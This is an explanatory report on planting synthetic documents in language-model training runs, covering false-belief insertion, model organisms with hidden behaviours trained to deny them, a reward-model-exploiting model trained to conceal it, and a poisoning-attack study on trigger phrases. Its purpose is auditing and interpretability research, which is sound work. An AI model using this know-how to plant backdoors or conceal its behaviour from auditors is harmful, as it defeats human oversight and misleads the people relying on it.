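# Inserting synthetic content during pretraining instead of after it

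## What does inserting content during pretraining mean, and why do it?

Inserting synthetic content during pretraining means writing documents about things that do not exist, such as an invented government of Mars or a charter for fictional ship dispatchers, and adding them to the text on which a large language model is pretrained. Researchers then know that the model was trained on these documents, at what stage, and how many times. The more common practice, post-hoc insertion, is to take a model whose training is already complete and train it a little further on documents of the same kind. The main difference is when the model is trained on the documents, which can be identical in both cases.

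### Planted content as an answer key

Interpretability research develops methods for working out what a model has learned, often from its internal computations as well as its replies. These methods are hard to score on an ordinary model because nobody has an independent record of what it learned. If a method indicates that a model secretly favours one country, researchers have no such record to check the finding against, and if the method misses something, nobody notices. Planting content gives researchers a record of something the method should find.

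Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *AuditBench*, on this principle. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. Because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted in each model, they could use a second language model to check the guesses and then compare the tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that feeds the model many varied openings of plain text to continue.

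A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fact, quirk or flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. Results on model organisms generalise only if the organisms sufficiently resemble the models that companies deploy, an assumption that *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) states explicitly.

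Research on memorisation needs planted content for a related reason. With an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because it appeared many times in the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) therefore randomised how many times each text appeared, from zero to 256, so that repetition was no longer correlated with simplicity.

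Using invented subject matter also helps rule out other sources for what the model learns. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used passages about entities such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. No other text mentions that government, so anything the model knows about its policies must come from the inserted passages.

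### How a language model is trained

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The next-token loss measures how poorly it predicted the token that did come. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t from 1 to T. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. At each training step, software works out how a small change in each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would change the loss on a batch of text, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The formula contains no term for truth. A false sentence that recurs in the data becomes more probable in the same way as a true one, which is why insertion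 works at all.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory whose OLMo models appear throughout research in this field. Ai2 has published every stage of the model's training, which makes the stages easy to follow. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, lets the model handle longer texts. All three stages use the next-token loss, and together they produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

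Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good replies to example requests. In preference training, it is trained on pairs of replies, one marked as better, to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. The usual algorithm for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining.

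During a long run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can later resume. A faithful restart also requires the optimizer state, which in most training software includes momentum, a running average of recent adjustments used to update the weights. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, each step kept nine tenths of the previous average, so the contribution of any one batch fell to about half a percent of its initial size after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Because of momentum, the probability of a newly inserted fact keeps rising for several steps after the model trains on it, and a run restarted without its optimizer state begins with different updates than the original run would have made. Chang and colleagues restored this state, along with the schedule that sets the size of each step, before they inserted anything.

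Few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints and training data that such a restart requires. Minjoon Seo, one of Chang's co-authors, complained in Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) that other sufficiently good models came without either their data or their checkpoints. More of this material has since become available, at least for small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announced five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and the training data.

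### Synthetic documents

The standard way to produce the content is synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In SDF, a language model generates documents that refer to a chosen claim, and the target model then trains on them as if they were additional pretraining data (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*).

The first step takes most of the design work. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and extract key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that could plausibly mention it and turns each type into more specific ideas. It then writes several documents for each idea and revises them for realism and consistency. In one example, the false facts are that a good cake needs frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees. The researchers trained Claude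 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on 40,000 such documents for each universe.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across a wide range of contexts. By that standard, SDF inserted most of the claims they tried and was least successful with the egregiously false ones. Their results also show why behaviour alone can mislead. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the prompt presented the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, Haiku picked the true one.

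The synthetic documents are plain text, without the alternating turns of a chat, so researchers can mix them into a corpus at any training stage that uses the next-token loss, even though the technique's name suggests that it is for finished models.

### Two ways of looking inside

Since answers vary with the question, researchers also examine activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple test of whether a property can be read from these activations. To build theirs, Wang, Griffin and colleagues subtracted the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones, which gives a direction. The further a new statement's activation lies along this direction, the more the model represents the statement as it represents true ones. They fitted the probe to 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations,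 and it separated true from false statements about cities and about the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 0.95. The same probe can measure a model's belief in an inserted claim without relying on its replies.

Model diffing compares two related models, usually one from before some training and one from after it. Both process the same text, and the researcher subtracts the earlier model's activations from those of the later one, δ = h(after) − h(before). The difference reflects what the training changed. The choice of earlier model is obvious for content inserted after pretraining, but less obvious for content inserted during it, because the difference between the checkpoint before insertion and the finished assistant also contains everything else the model learned in between.

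### Where the content can go in

Researchers have inserted content at every main stage of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented the dispatchers' charter to test whether documents about a set of principles would influence how a model interprets its later training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared model organisms that had acquired the same quirk through different training methods, including one that acquired it through the model's own preference training.

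| Insertion point | Example |
|---|---|
| From the first token of pretraining | Wei and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. |
| At a resumed intermediate checkpoint | Chang and colleagues restarted OLMo after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and inserted fictional passages. |
| At midtraining | Baines and colleagues trained base models on charter documents, mixed one to one with ordinary text, before any instruction tuning. |
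| Within post-training | Szablewski and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B with quirk-related preference pairs built into its data. |
| After post-training | Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, both finished assistants, on synthetic documents. |

The rows are ordered by how much training follows the insertion, from most to least. Content included from the first token of pretraining has to persist through all later training, whereas no training follows content added after post-training unless the researchers add another stage.

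Researchers have inserted content at midtraining in two different ways. Baines and colleagues added their own midtraining stage to base models released by other organisations. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, starting from the released checkpoint and its optimizer state, and replaced about 0.2% of the training sequences with documents of their choice. They used Ai2's original run, which did not include those documents, as the comparison.

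According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "midtraining" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it "lacks a standard definition". It usually refers to a stage between pretraining and post-training, but not always.

A training stage's starting checkpoint is a safer guide than its name to when content was inserted. For example, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a well-known model organism to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it with public weights. They call their first stage "Mid-Training" because it uses plain documents to simulate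 additional pretraining, but it starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training. The original also appears to have been trained on documents after post-training, and then post-trained further. Both models therefore belong in the last row of the table, and neither is evidence about content inserted before a model became an assistant.

### Why earlier insertion might matter

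One reason to insert content during pretraining is that fine-tuning a finished model on a single narrow subject may store the content in an artificial form that is unusually easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) could identify the subject of such fine-tuning from activations on unrelated web text. If that holds generally, a detection method could score well on model organisms given a flaw this way and still fail on a model that acquired the same flaw through ordinary training.

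Researchers disagree about the cause. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes regardless of the input, because no other text in the data penalises this. If so, mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data might remove most of the problem without changing when the documents are inserted. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, suspect instead that the new documents interfere with what the model learned in post-training. They regard insertion during pretraining or midtraining as the faithful procedure and training the finished model as a shortcut. If they are right, better-mixed data would not be enough, and the documents would have to be inserted before post-training, or at least be used to train a copy of the model that has not been post-trained.

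The choice of when to insert the content therefore depends on whether a model trained on it earlier stores it more naturally, the way it stores facts from ordinary text. It also depends on how much extra time and compute early insertion takes, since every change to the documents then requires a new round of post-training before anyone can measure its effect.

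## How is synthetic content put into an open training run?

The procedure is much the same whether the content goes in at the start of training, at a resumed checkpoint or at midtraining. Researchers choose content that the model cannot already know, generate documents about it, and search the training corpus for other text with the same information. They then decide how often the model will see the documents, add them to the data, train the model, and compare it with one trained without them.

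### Inventing the facts

Researchers use invented people, places and events because it is very hard to remove real knowledge from a corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OLMo 2 from learning real facts, such as which country a town is in, by resuming training at early checkpoints and replacing the documents that mention both the town and the country. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentions either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

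The documents should still read like ordinary web pages, since otherwise the model may learn them as an unusual kind of text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out that Chang and colleagues' passages rely heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their own dataset to avoid science fiction and fantasy.

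GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the text at every stage. It first wrote short premises, called seed events. Each prompt supplied some unusual words and a year so that the premises would differ. It then expanded each premise into a "fictsheet", a structured outline of the people, places and other details. From each outline it wrote documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post. Finally, it wrote questions and answers about each document.

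The target model trains on the documents but not on the questions. A model that has memorised a document can continue it exactly, so researchers need differently worded questions to test whether it can use the facts. Some questions about invented events are easy to guess, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the supporting document. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

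### Writing each fact in many forms

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained base models from the Llama and Gemma families on batches of 5% fictional text and 95% web text. At first, the loss fell on both the training documents and held-out documents about the same events. Later, the training loss kept falling towards zero while the held-out loss rose, because the models were memorising exact wording. Most of the useful learning therefore happened in the first few repetitions.

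Models trained only on fictsheets overfitted almost immediately and improved least on the questions, even though fictsheets state the facts most directly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the training set contained only about 66 fictsheets, so training repeated each one far more often than it repeated the longer documents.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for varied rewriting in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They started with a small collection of articles and books (about 1.3 million tokens). A language model listed the entities in each text, then wrote new passages about how pairs and groups of them were related, producing about 455 million tokens. Continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B on the original texts alone did not help it answer questions about them from memory. Training on the new passages raised its accuracy from about 39% to about 56%, and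 simple paraphrases of the originals helped much less. A likely reason is that each new passage presents a fact in a different context, so the model cannot lower its loss by learning one fixed string of words.

Even when the inserted text is varied, accuracy on questions about it can overstate what a model learned from it. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues held out a third of the seed events, and the models improved on multiple-choice questions about those events almost as much as on questions about events in the training data. Part of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the specific facts. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's fictional answers tend to look like, or the held-out events may have overlapped with the training events more than intended. Researchers who report accuracy on inserted facts should also test the model on unseen events from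 the same generator, and count only the difference as learning of the inserted facts.

### Searching the corpus for matches

Searching for the exact string is usually enough to check whether the training data already contains an invented name. Claims about real subjects are harder to check, because other documents can give the same information in different words. *Rewriting History* compared BM25, which ranks documents by keyword, with a neural method that compares numerical representations of meaning. On all three question sets and at both model sizes, accuracy fell more when the top documents from BM25 were replaced than when those from the neural method were. A 1-billion-parameter model lost 41.5 points on science questions with BM25 and 30.4 with the neural method. Accuracy stayed well above guessing in both cases, so neither method found every relevant document.

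Standard decontamination filters match shared runs of words, so they miss paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a search of OLMo 3's training corpus by meaning found close equivalents for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming test and for every problem in another test, MBPP. A researcher who wants to plant a "new" mathematical trick or safety argument in such a corpus should expect it to already contain something similar. Changing the names in the inserted text does not help if the idea is already in the corpus.

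### What the developer must have published

Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint M₀, trained it on an ordered set of batches D, and obtained M₁. A researcher who has M₀ and D can replace some documents in D to get D′, repeat the training, and obtain M₁′. The differences between M₁ and M₁′ then come from the replaced documents, apart from some hardware noise. Any faithful restart requires the optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, and this experiment also requires the training code and the exact order of the data. A researcher with only the weights can continue pretraining but can't repeat part of the original run.

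The first *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps, and tools for seeing which data the model trained on at each step. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints from every stage together with the following data:

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Text used in training | Larger pool it came from | Smaller sample for cheap experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
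| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | 640 billion tokens | none listed |
| Post-training | Dolci datasets for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | not applicable | not applicable |

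Ai2 also released the training code and logs, and its software for removing duplicates and test questions. The checkpoint names give the stage and step, such as "stage1-step10000", according to a copy of Ai2's model card on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service. The checkpoints that load in the standard Hugging Face library contain weights but no optimizer state. Those in the format of OLMo-core, Ai2's training software, contain both, so researchers should check which kind they have before trying to resume a run.

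Ettinger and colleagues midtrained two copies of the 32B model in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and then merged their weights. Documents inserted into the training data of only one copy would probably have a weaker effect after the merge, so a researcher who repeats this stage should insert them into the data for both.

Two newer releases are also worth considering. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7B model trained on the same number of tokens as OLMo 3 7B, with slightly better average scores, such as 55.1 against 54.6 in mathematics. The Olmicro models of November 2026 are smaller, and Ai2 saved most of their checkpoints every 1,000 steps so that researchers could resume training from them. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine. Both families replace most of the usual attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward.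 Interpretability tools written for ordinary transformers may therefore need changes, so OLMo 3 remains the simpler choice for testing them.

### Setting the dose and schedule

Researchers usually replace some of the ordinary text with synthetic documents instead of adding the documents to it. OLMo-core requires the total number of steps in advance because the learning-rate schedule depends on it. Extra documents would lengthen the run and shift the schedule, so the altered run would differ from the original in more than its content.

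The simplest method is to insert the text a fixed number of times, spread evenly or at set intervals. According to Ai2, Chang and colleagues inserted text roughly every 100 steps and left the rest of each batch unchanged. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead adjusted the frequency as they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Every 1,000 steps, their software measured the probability that the model assigned to a set of fictional facts and changed how often those facts appeared in the upcoming data. By the end, the probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. The inserted text totaled 26 million tokens, about 0.012% of the run's 210 billion.

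This approach suits a researcher who only needs a model that knows the fact. It is a poor way to study how many exposures learning a fact requires, because the number of exposures depends on how well the model has already learned it.

### Training on the altered data

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Most schedules raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, so a single exposure to a document moves the weights less near the end. When Nadkarni and colleagues resumed OLMo 2, they kept the original optimizer state, learning rate and schedule. Continued pretraining from a finished base model needs a new schedule, because the original rate has fallen close to zero. If the new rate is too high, the model can lose older knowledge, and if it is too low, the inserted documents may have little effect.

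Bordt and Pawelczyk could train on only about a nineteenth of the tokens in the original run, so they followed Ai2's learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000. For a fair comparison, they also continued training Ai2's own checkpoint from step 90,000, lowering the rate in the same way but without the inserted text.

Replay data keeps the model close to its normal distribution of text. The unchanged part of each batch does this in a resumed run, but researchers have to add replay data in continued pretraining. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried batches in which all or half of the text was fictional, the models appeared to memorise the wording with no period of generalisation. With 5% fictional text, the models' loss on ordinary web text did not rise much. Because the training data of Llama and Gemma is unpublished, Kirchenbauer and colleagues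 used Ai2's open Dolma corpus instead. Researchers who use OLMo can replay the model's own training data.

A further choice is whether to update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is common in post-hoc insertion, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the correction has rank 32, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. This saves a lot of memory. However, ordinary pretraining changes all the weights, and a fact learned through a small correction may be stored differently from the facts around it, so full-weight training is better for imitating pretraining.

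### Checking against an untouched model

After training, researchers ask both models the held-out questions and compare their performance on unrelated tasks. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, replacing 1.8% of the training tokens, and the insertions did almost no general damage. The model's validation loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the model trained without them, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%.

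Researchers need repeated runs to measure small differences. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same steps from the same checkpoint on identical data, which they attribute to the way training is distributed across GPUs. They ran each condition three or five times and reported the spread.

When the inserted content is a false belief, it also helps to test a model that wasn't trained on that content but has the claim in its prompt. Wang, Griffin and colleagues did this. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* defends the comparison by arguing that a model can repeat a claim from its prompt without believing it. If the prompted model passes a test as easily as the trained one, the test cannot show that training produced a belief.

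### A worked example with OLMo 3

The public model "mats-gf-olmo3-7b-planted-beliefs" is a small-scale example of the procedure. Its model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, describes it as a test for training-data attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to the documents that caused it.

The developers started from the finished OLMo 3 7B base model and trained it for two epochs (two passes) on about 160 million tokens. Planted documents made up 4.9% of the tokens. There were 8,000 documents for the false belief that cakes should bake at 450°F, another 8,000 for an invented claim about the geology of Antarctica, and 1,500 paraphrases of 500 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rest was replay data, 262,000 documents from OLMo 3's own pretraining mix. The amounts work out as follows:

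- Planted tokens: 160 million × 0.049 ≈ 7.8 million per epoch, or 15.7 million over both.
- Planted documents: 8,000 + 8,000 + 1,500 = 17,500.
- Average length: 7.84 million ÷ 17,500 ≈ 448 tokens.
- Training steps: with about 512,000 tokens per batch, roughly 313 per epoch and 625 in total.
- Planted documents per batch: 17,500 ÷ 313 ≈ 56, including about 26 for each false belief.

The mathematics paraphrases are probably shorter than the other documents, so the average for the belief documents is likely somewhat higher. It cannot be much above 490 tokens, which would be the average if the paraphrases had no tokens. The replay documents average about 580 tokens, so length alone would not make the planted documents stand out.

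The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over 50 steps and then declined along a cosine curve. After training, the model expressed one false belief in 65% of tests and the other in 82.5%, compared with 5% for the base model. All three figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would be consistent with 40 test answers per belief. If that is the sample size, chance could easily explain the gap between the two beliefs, but not the increase over the base model.

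This is good evidence that about 8,000 short documents, each seen twice, can plant a false belief in a 7B base model even when 95% of the training text is ordinary. The card lists no control trained only on the replay data, but ordinary web text is very unlikely to teach a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

### Common failures

Adding paraphrased mathematics questions to the same model's training data did not raise its GSM8K score. The dose was plausibly too low, since the model saw only three paraphrases of each question, twice each. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that four exposures to test questions during pretraining raised scores by about one percentage point, while 144 exposures raised them by 19 points. When the dose is too low, the loss on the inserted text hardly differs between the trained and untouched models, and more exposures or a higher learning rate should help.

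When a model has memorised the wording of the inserted documents without gaining usable knowledge, its loss on them falls sharply and it can continue them word for word, but its answers to held-out questions do not improve. More repetition makes this worse. The remedy is to use more varied documents and a larger share of replay data.

If the model answers the held-out questions better than chance before any insertion, the content may already have been in the corpus. The 5% rate in the OLMo 3 example is low enough to rule out a serious problem. When the rate is high, researchers have to drop the affected questions or invent new facts.

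Data preparation can also split documents. Training software commonly joins documents into one stream and cuts it into sequences of fixed length, and the model cannot use text from the other side of a cut. With 4,096-token sequences, a 448-token document has about an 11% chance of containing a cut (448 ÷ 4,096), and a 2,000-token document has nearly a 50% chance. The second part of a split document may then refer to "the ministry" when only the first part gives its name. The model will probably recall facts from the ends of documents less well than facts from the beginnings. Researchers can prevent this by placing each document whole within a sequence, as Wei and colleagues did when they spliced their texts between existing documents. They can also decode some of the prepared training batches into text and read them before the run begins.

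## What can two training runs that differ only in inserted documents prove?

A model can learn invented facts only from the inserted documents, but most other effects of inserted content are harder to trace. If a model recites a page of a real novel that researchers inserted, the page may have been easy to predict, or the model may have seen it quoted on websites. If the model scores slightly lower in arithmetic, the inserted documents may have caused the drop, or the run may have turned out a little worse by chance. A twin run, which is the same except that it leaves out the inserted documents, shows what the model would have done without them.

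### The effect as a difference

Call the model trained on ordinary data M, and its twin trained with the inserted documents M′. Let Y be any outcome that researchers can measure on both, such as accuracy on a set of questions or the log probability of a sentence. The effect of the documents is

τ = Y(M′) − Y(M)

Suppose M′ answers 40% of the questions about an inserted text correctly and M answers 25%. The effect of inserting the text is 15 percentage points, and the other 25 come from guessing or the ordinary data. Everything the two runs share, including the architecture, the other documents and the learning-rate schedule, contributes to both scores and cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

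A single ordinary run shows only a correlation between repetition and memorisation, because texts that recur often also tend to be simpler.

Researchers can remove this problem by choosing at random which items go in and how many copies of each. Every item is then a small experiment, and one pair of models can contain thousands. Write A′(k) for the average score of M′ on the items it saw k times, and A(k) for the average score of M on the same items, which M never saw. Then

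A′(k) − A(k) = [A′(k) − A′(0)] + [A′(0) − A(0)] + [A(0) − A(k)]

- A′(k) − A′(0) compares items that M′ saw k times with similar items it never saw.
- A′(0) − A(0) is the spillover, meaning how much training on the inserted items changed the score on similar items that were left out.
- A(0) − A(k) is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of items. Randomisation keeps it small but rarely makes it exactly zero.

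A single run with random insertions gives only A′(k) − A′(0). Measuring the spillover and the difference in difficulty requires the twin.

### The design of Hubble

*Hubble* is the largest set of models built on this plan. Wei and colleagues trained eight core models as four twin pairs, one pair for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). In each pair, the standard model was trained on filtered web text and the perturbed model on the same text with insertions.

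The inserted texts cover three concerns about memorisation: passages from books and Wikipedia for copyright; biographies, court records and chats for privacy; and benchmark questions with their answers for test contamination. Many of the biographies describe fictional people. Software drew each person's nationality and occupation from a database of real people, chose a plausible name, birthplace and university to match, and made up a birth date, an email address and an identification number.

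Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (fewer levels for the smaller datasets). They assigned fewer items to the high counts, with about 28 times as many items at zero as at 256. This kept the insertions to 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 training sequences, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. A batch of 1,024 sequences contained about 17 insertions in the smaller corpus and 3.4 in the larger.

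Each training sequence is 2,048 tokens long and usually contains several documents, separated by end-of-document markers. To insert an item, the software picked a sequence at random and spliced the item, with its own markers, between two of the documents. It then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the item. No sequence received more than one item, and the other documents kept their places, so both twins trained on almost the same batch at every step. However, inserted items are never split, unlike ordinary documents, which may make them slightly easier to learn.

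The copy counts would be wrong if the web text already contained the items, so Wei and colleagues searched the corpus for every item longer than 10 tokens. They deleted a training document if it contained the whole of an item of up to 40 tokens, or a continuous run of at least half the length of a longer item. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. They dropped short test questions instead of searching for them, because these would have matched too many documents. The search could not find paraphrases, but both twins trained on the same cleaned web text, so any remaining paraphrases affect both scores and largely cancel out of τ.

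### Spillover and interference

ELLie, an inserted test about sentences with missing words, shows why the twin is needed even when the insertions are random. The standard models scored close to zero, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on questions that were never inserted. Wei and colleagues found that many ELLie questions share a first sentence, so a question with zero copies often had a near-duplicate with 16 or more. A comparison within the perturbed model alone would have used the zero-copy questions as a baseline and missed most of the effect. Randomising whole groups of related items together avoids this problem.

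Spillover was milder for the fictional biographies. The perturbed models gave unseen biographies a higher probability than the standard models did, presumably because they had learned the template. Spillover can also be negative. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the perturbed models did worse than the standard models on unseen questions.

One type of insertion might also change how well the model learns another. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one type of insertion (copyright, privacy or test-set). The model with all three types matched each of these on the relevant evaluations. This supports comparisons between whole categories but doesn't rule out interference between particular items, as ELLie demonstrates.

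### Scoring membership inference and unlearning

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest method guesses that it was if the model's loss on the text is low. Some earlier benchmarks tested such methods on Wikipedia articles written before and after a model's training cutoff, so a method could do well by detecting when a text was written. *Hubble* avoids this problem by choosing at random which texts are members.

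The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The table gives the AUC of the loss method on the fictional biographies for three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the biography | 8B perturbed | 1B perturbed | 8B standard |
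|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

The standard model never saw any of the biographies, so its scores should be near 0.5, and they are. A much higher score would have meant that the two groups of texts differed in some way unrelated to training.

The twin run is most useful for faint effects. For passages from little-known books, the loss method scored 0.539 on the perturbed 8B model after a single exposure, which looks like weak evidence of memorisation. But the same passages scored 0.522 on the standard model, so more than half of the apparent signal arose because the inserted passages happened to be slightly easier to predict.

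The size of an effect also depends on the outcome measured. With four copies of each Wikipedia passage, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in loss for the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens. When they tested whether the model could continue a passage word for word, they found differences only at 16 copies. A null result on one measure is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing.

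Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. The standard twin provides a target because it shows how the model would behave if it had never seen the inserted text. Wei and colleagues took the items inserted 256 times and tried to make the largest perturbed model forget half of them and keep the other half. None of the three methods reached the target. All of them moved the model towards the standard twin on the half to be erased, but they also damaged its performance on the half to be kept and on unseen items of the same kind, which testing only the erased half would not have shown.

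### Dilution

The two perturbed 8B models were trained on the same inserted texts, repeated the same number of times, one in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and the other in a corpus of 500 billion. On nearly every task, additional copies of a text increased memorisation less when the corpus was larger, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution.

The likely reason is that copies were further apart in the longer run, which left more time for other updates to weaken the model's memory of the text. The shorter run had 48,000 training steps and the longer one 238,500, so a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 steps in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer. In further runs with insertions limited to part of training, models did forget texts once the insertions stopped.

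A longer training run differs from a shorter one in more than corpus size. It also has a longer learning-rate schedule and produces a better model overall. Each corpus size has its own matching run without the inserted documents, which controls for the better model but not for the schedule. Whether or not the schedule contributes to the difference, a number of copies that works in a short test run may be too low in a longer one.

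### Why a fixed number of poisoned documents can still be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict dilution. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data so that the model misbehaves when it reads a particular phrase. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet nearly the same small number of poisoned documents was enough for the attack to work at every size.

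Part of the explanation is that model size and corpus size grew together, whereas the dilution result comes from models of the same size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as the table of biographies shows, so Souly and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity can offset the extra text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined success.

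The kind of outcome probably matters more. The poisoned documents all taught one simple association, and the attack either worked or did not. *Hubble* measures how well a model recalls thousands of separate texts, each with its own number of copies. Even there, dilution has no effect once recall is complete. With 256 copies, both perturbed models in the table reached an AUC of 1.0 despite the difference in corpus size. A fixed number of documents can therefore be enough for an outcome that saturates early, while partial recall of a detailed text still falls as the corpus grows.

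In the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, the planted behaviour slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the poisoning results may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. *Hubble* is a better guide for researchers who want to plant a detailed set of facts. They will probably need more copies in a longer run.

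### Several experiments in one run

Training two models for every question is expensive. The ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk put into a single run share one untouched comparison model. This is valid only if the experiments do not affect each other. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the training data includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

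for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. The effect of experiment i is then Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none), so two models are enough to measure all ten effects.

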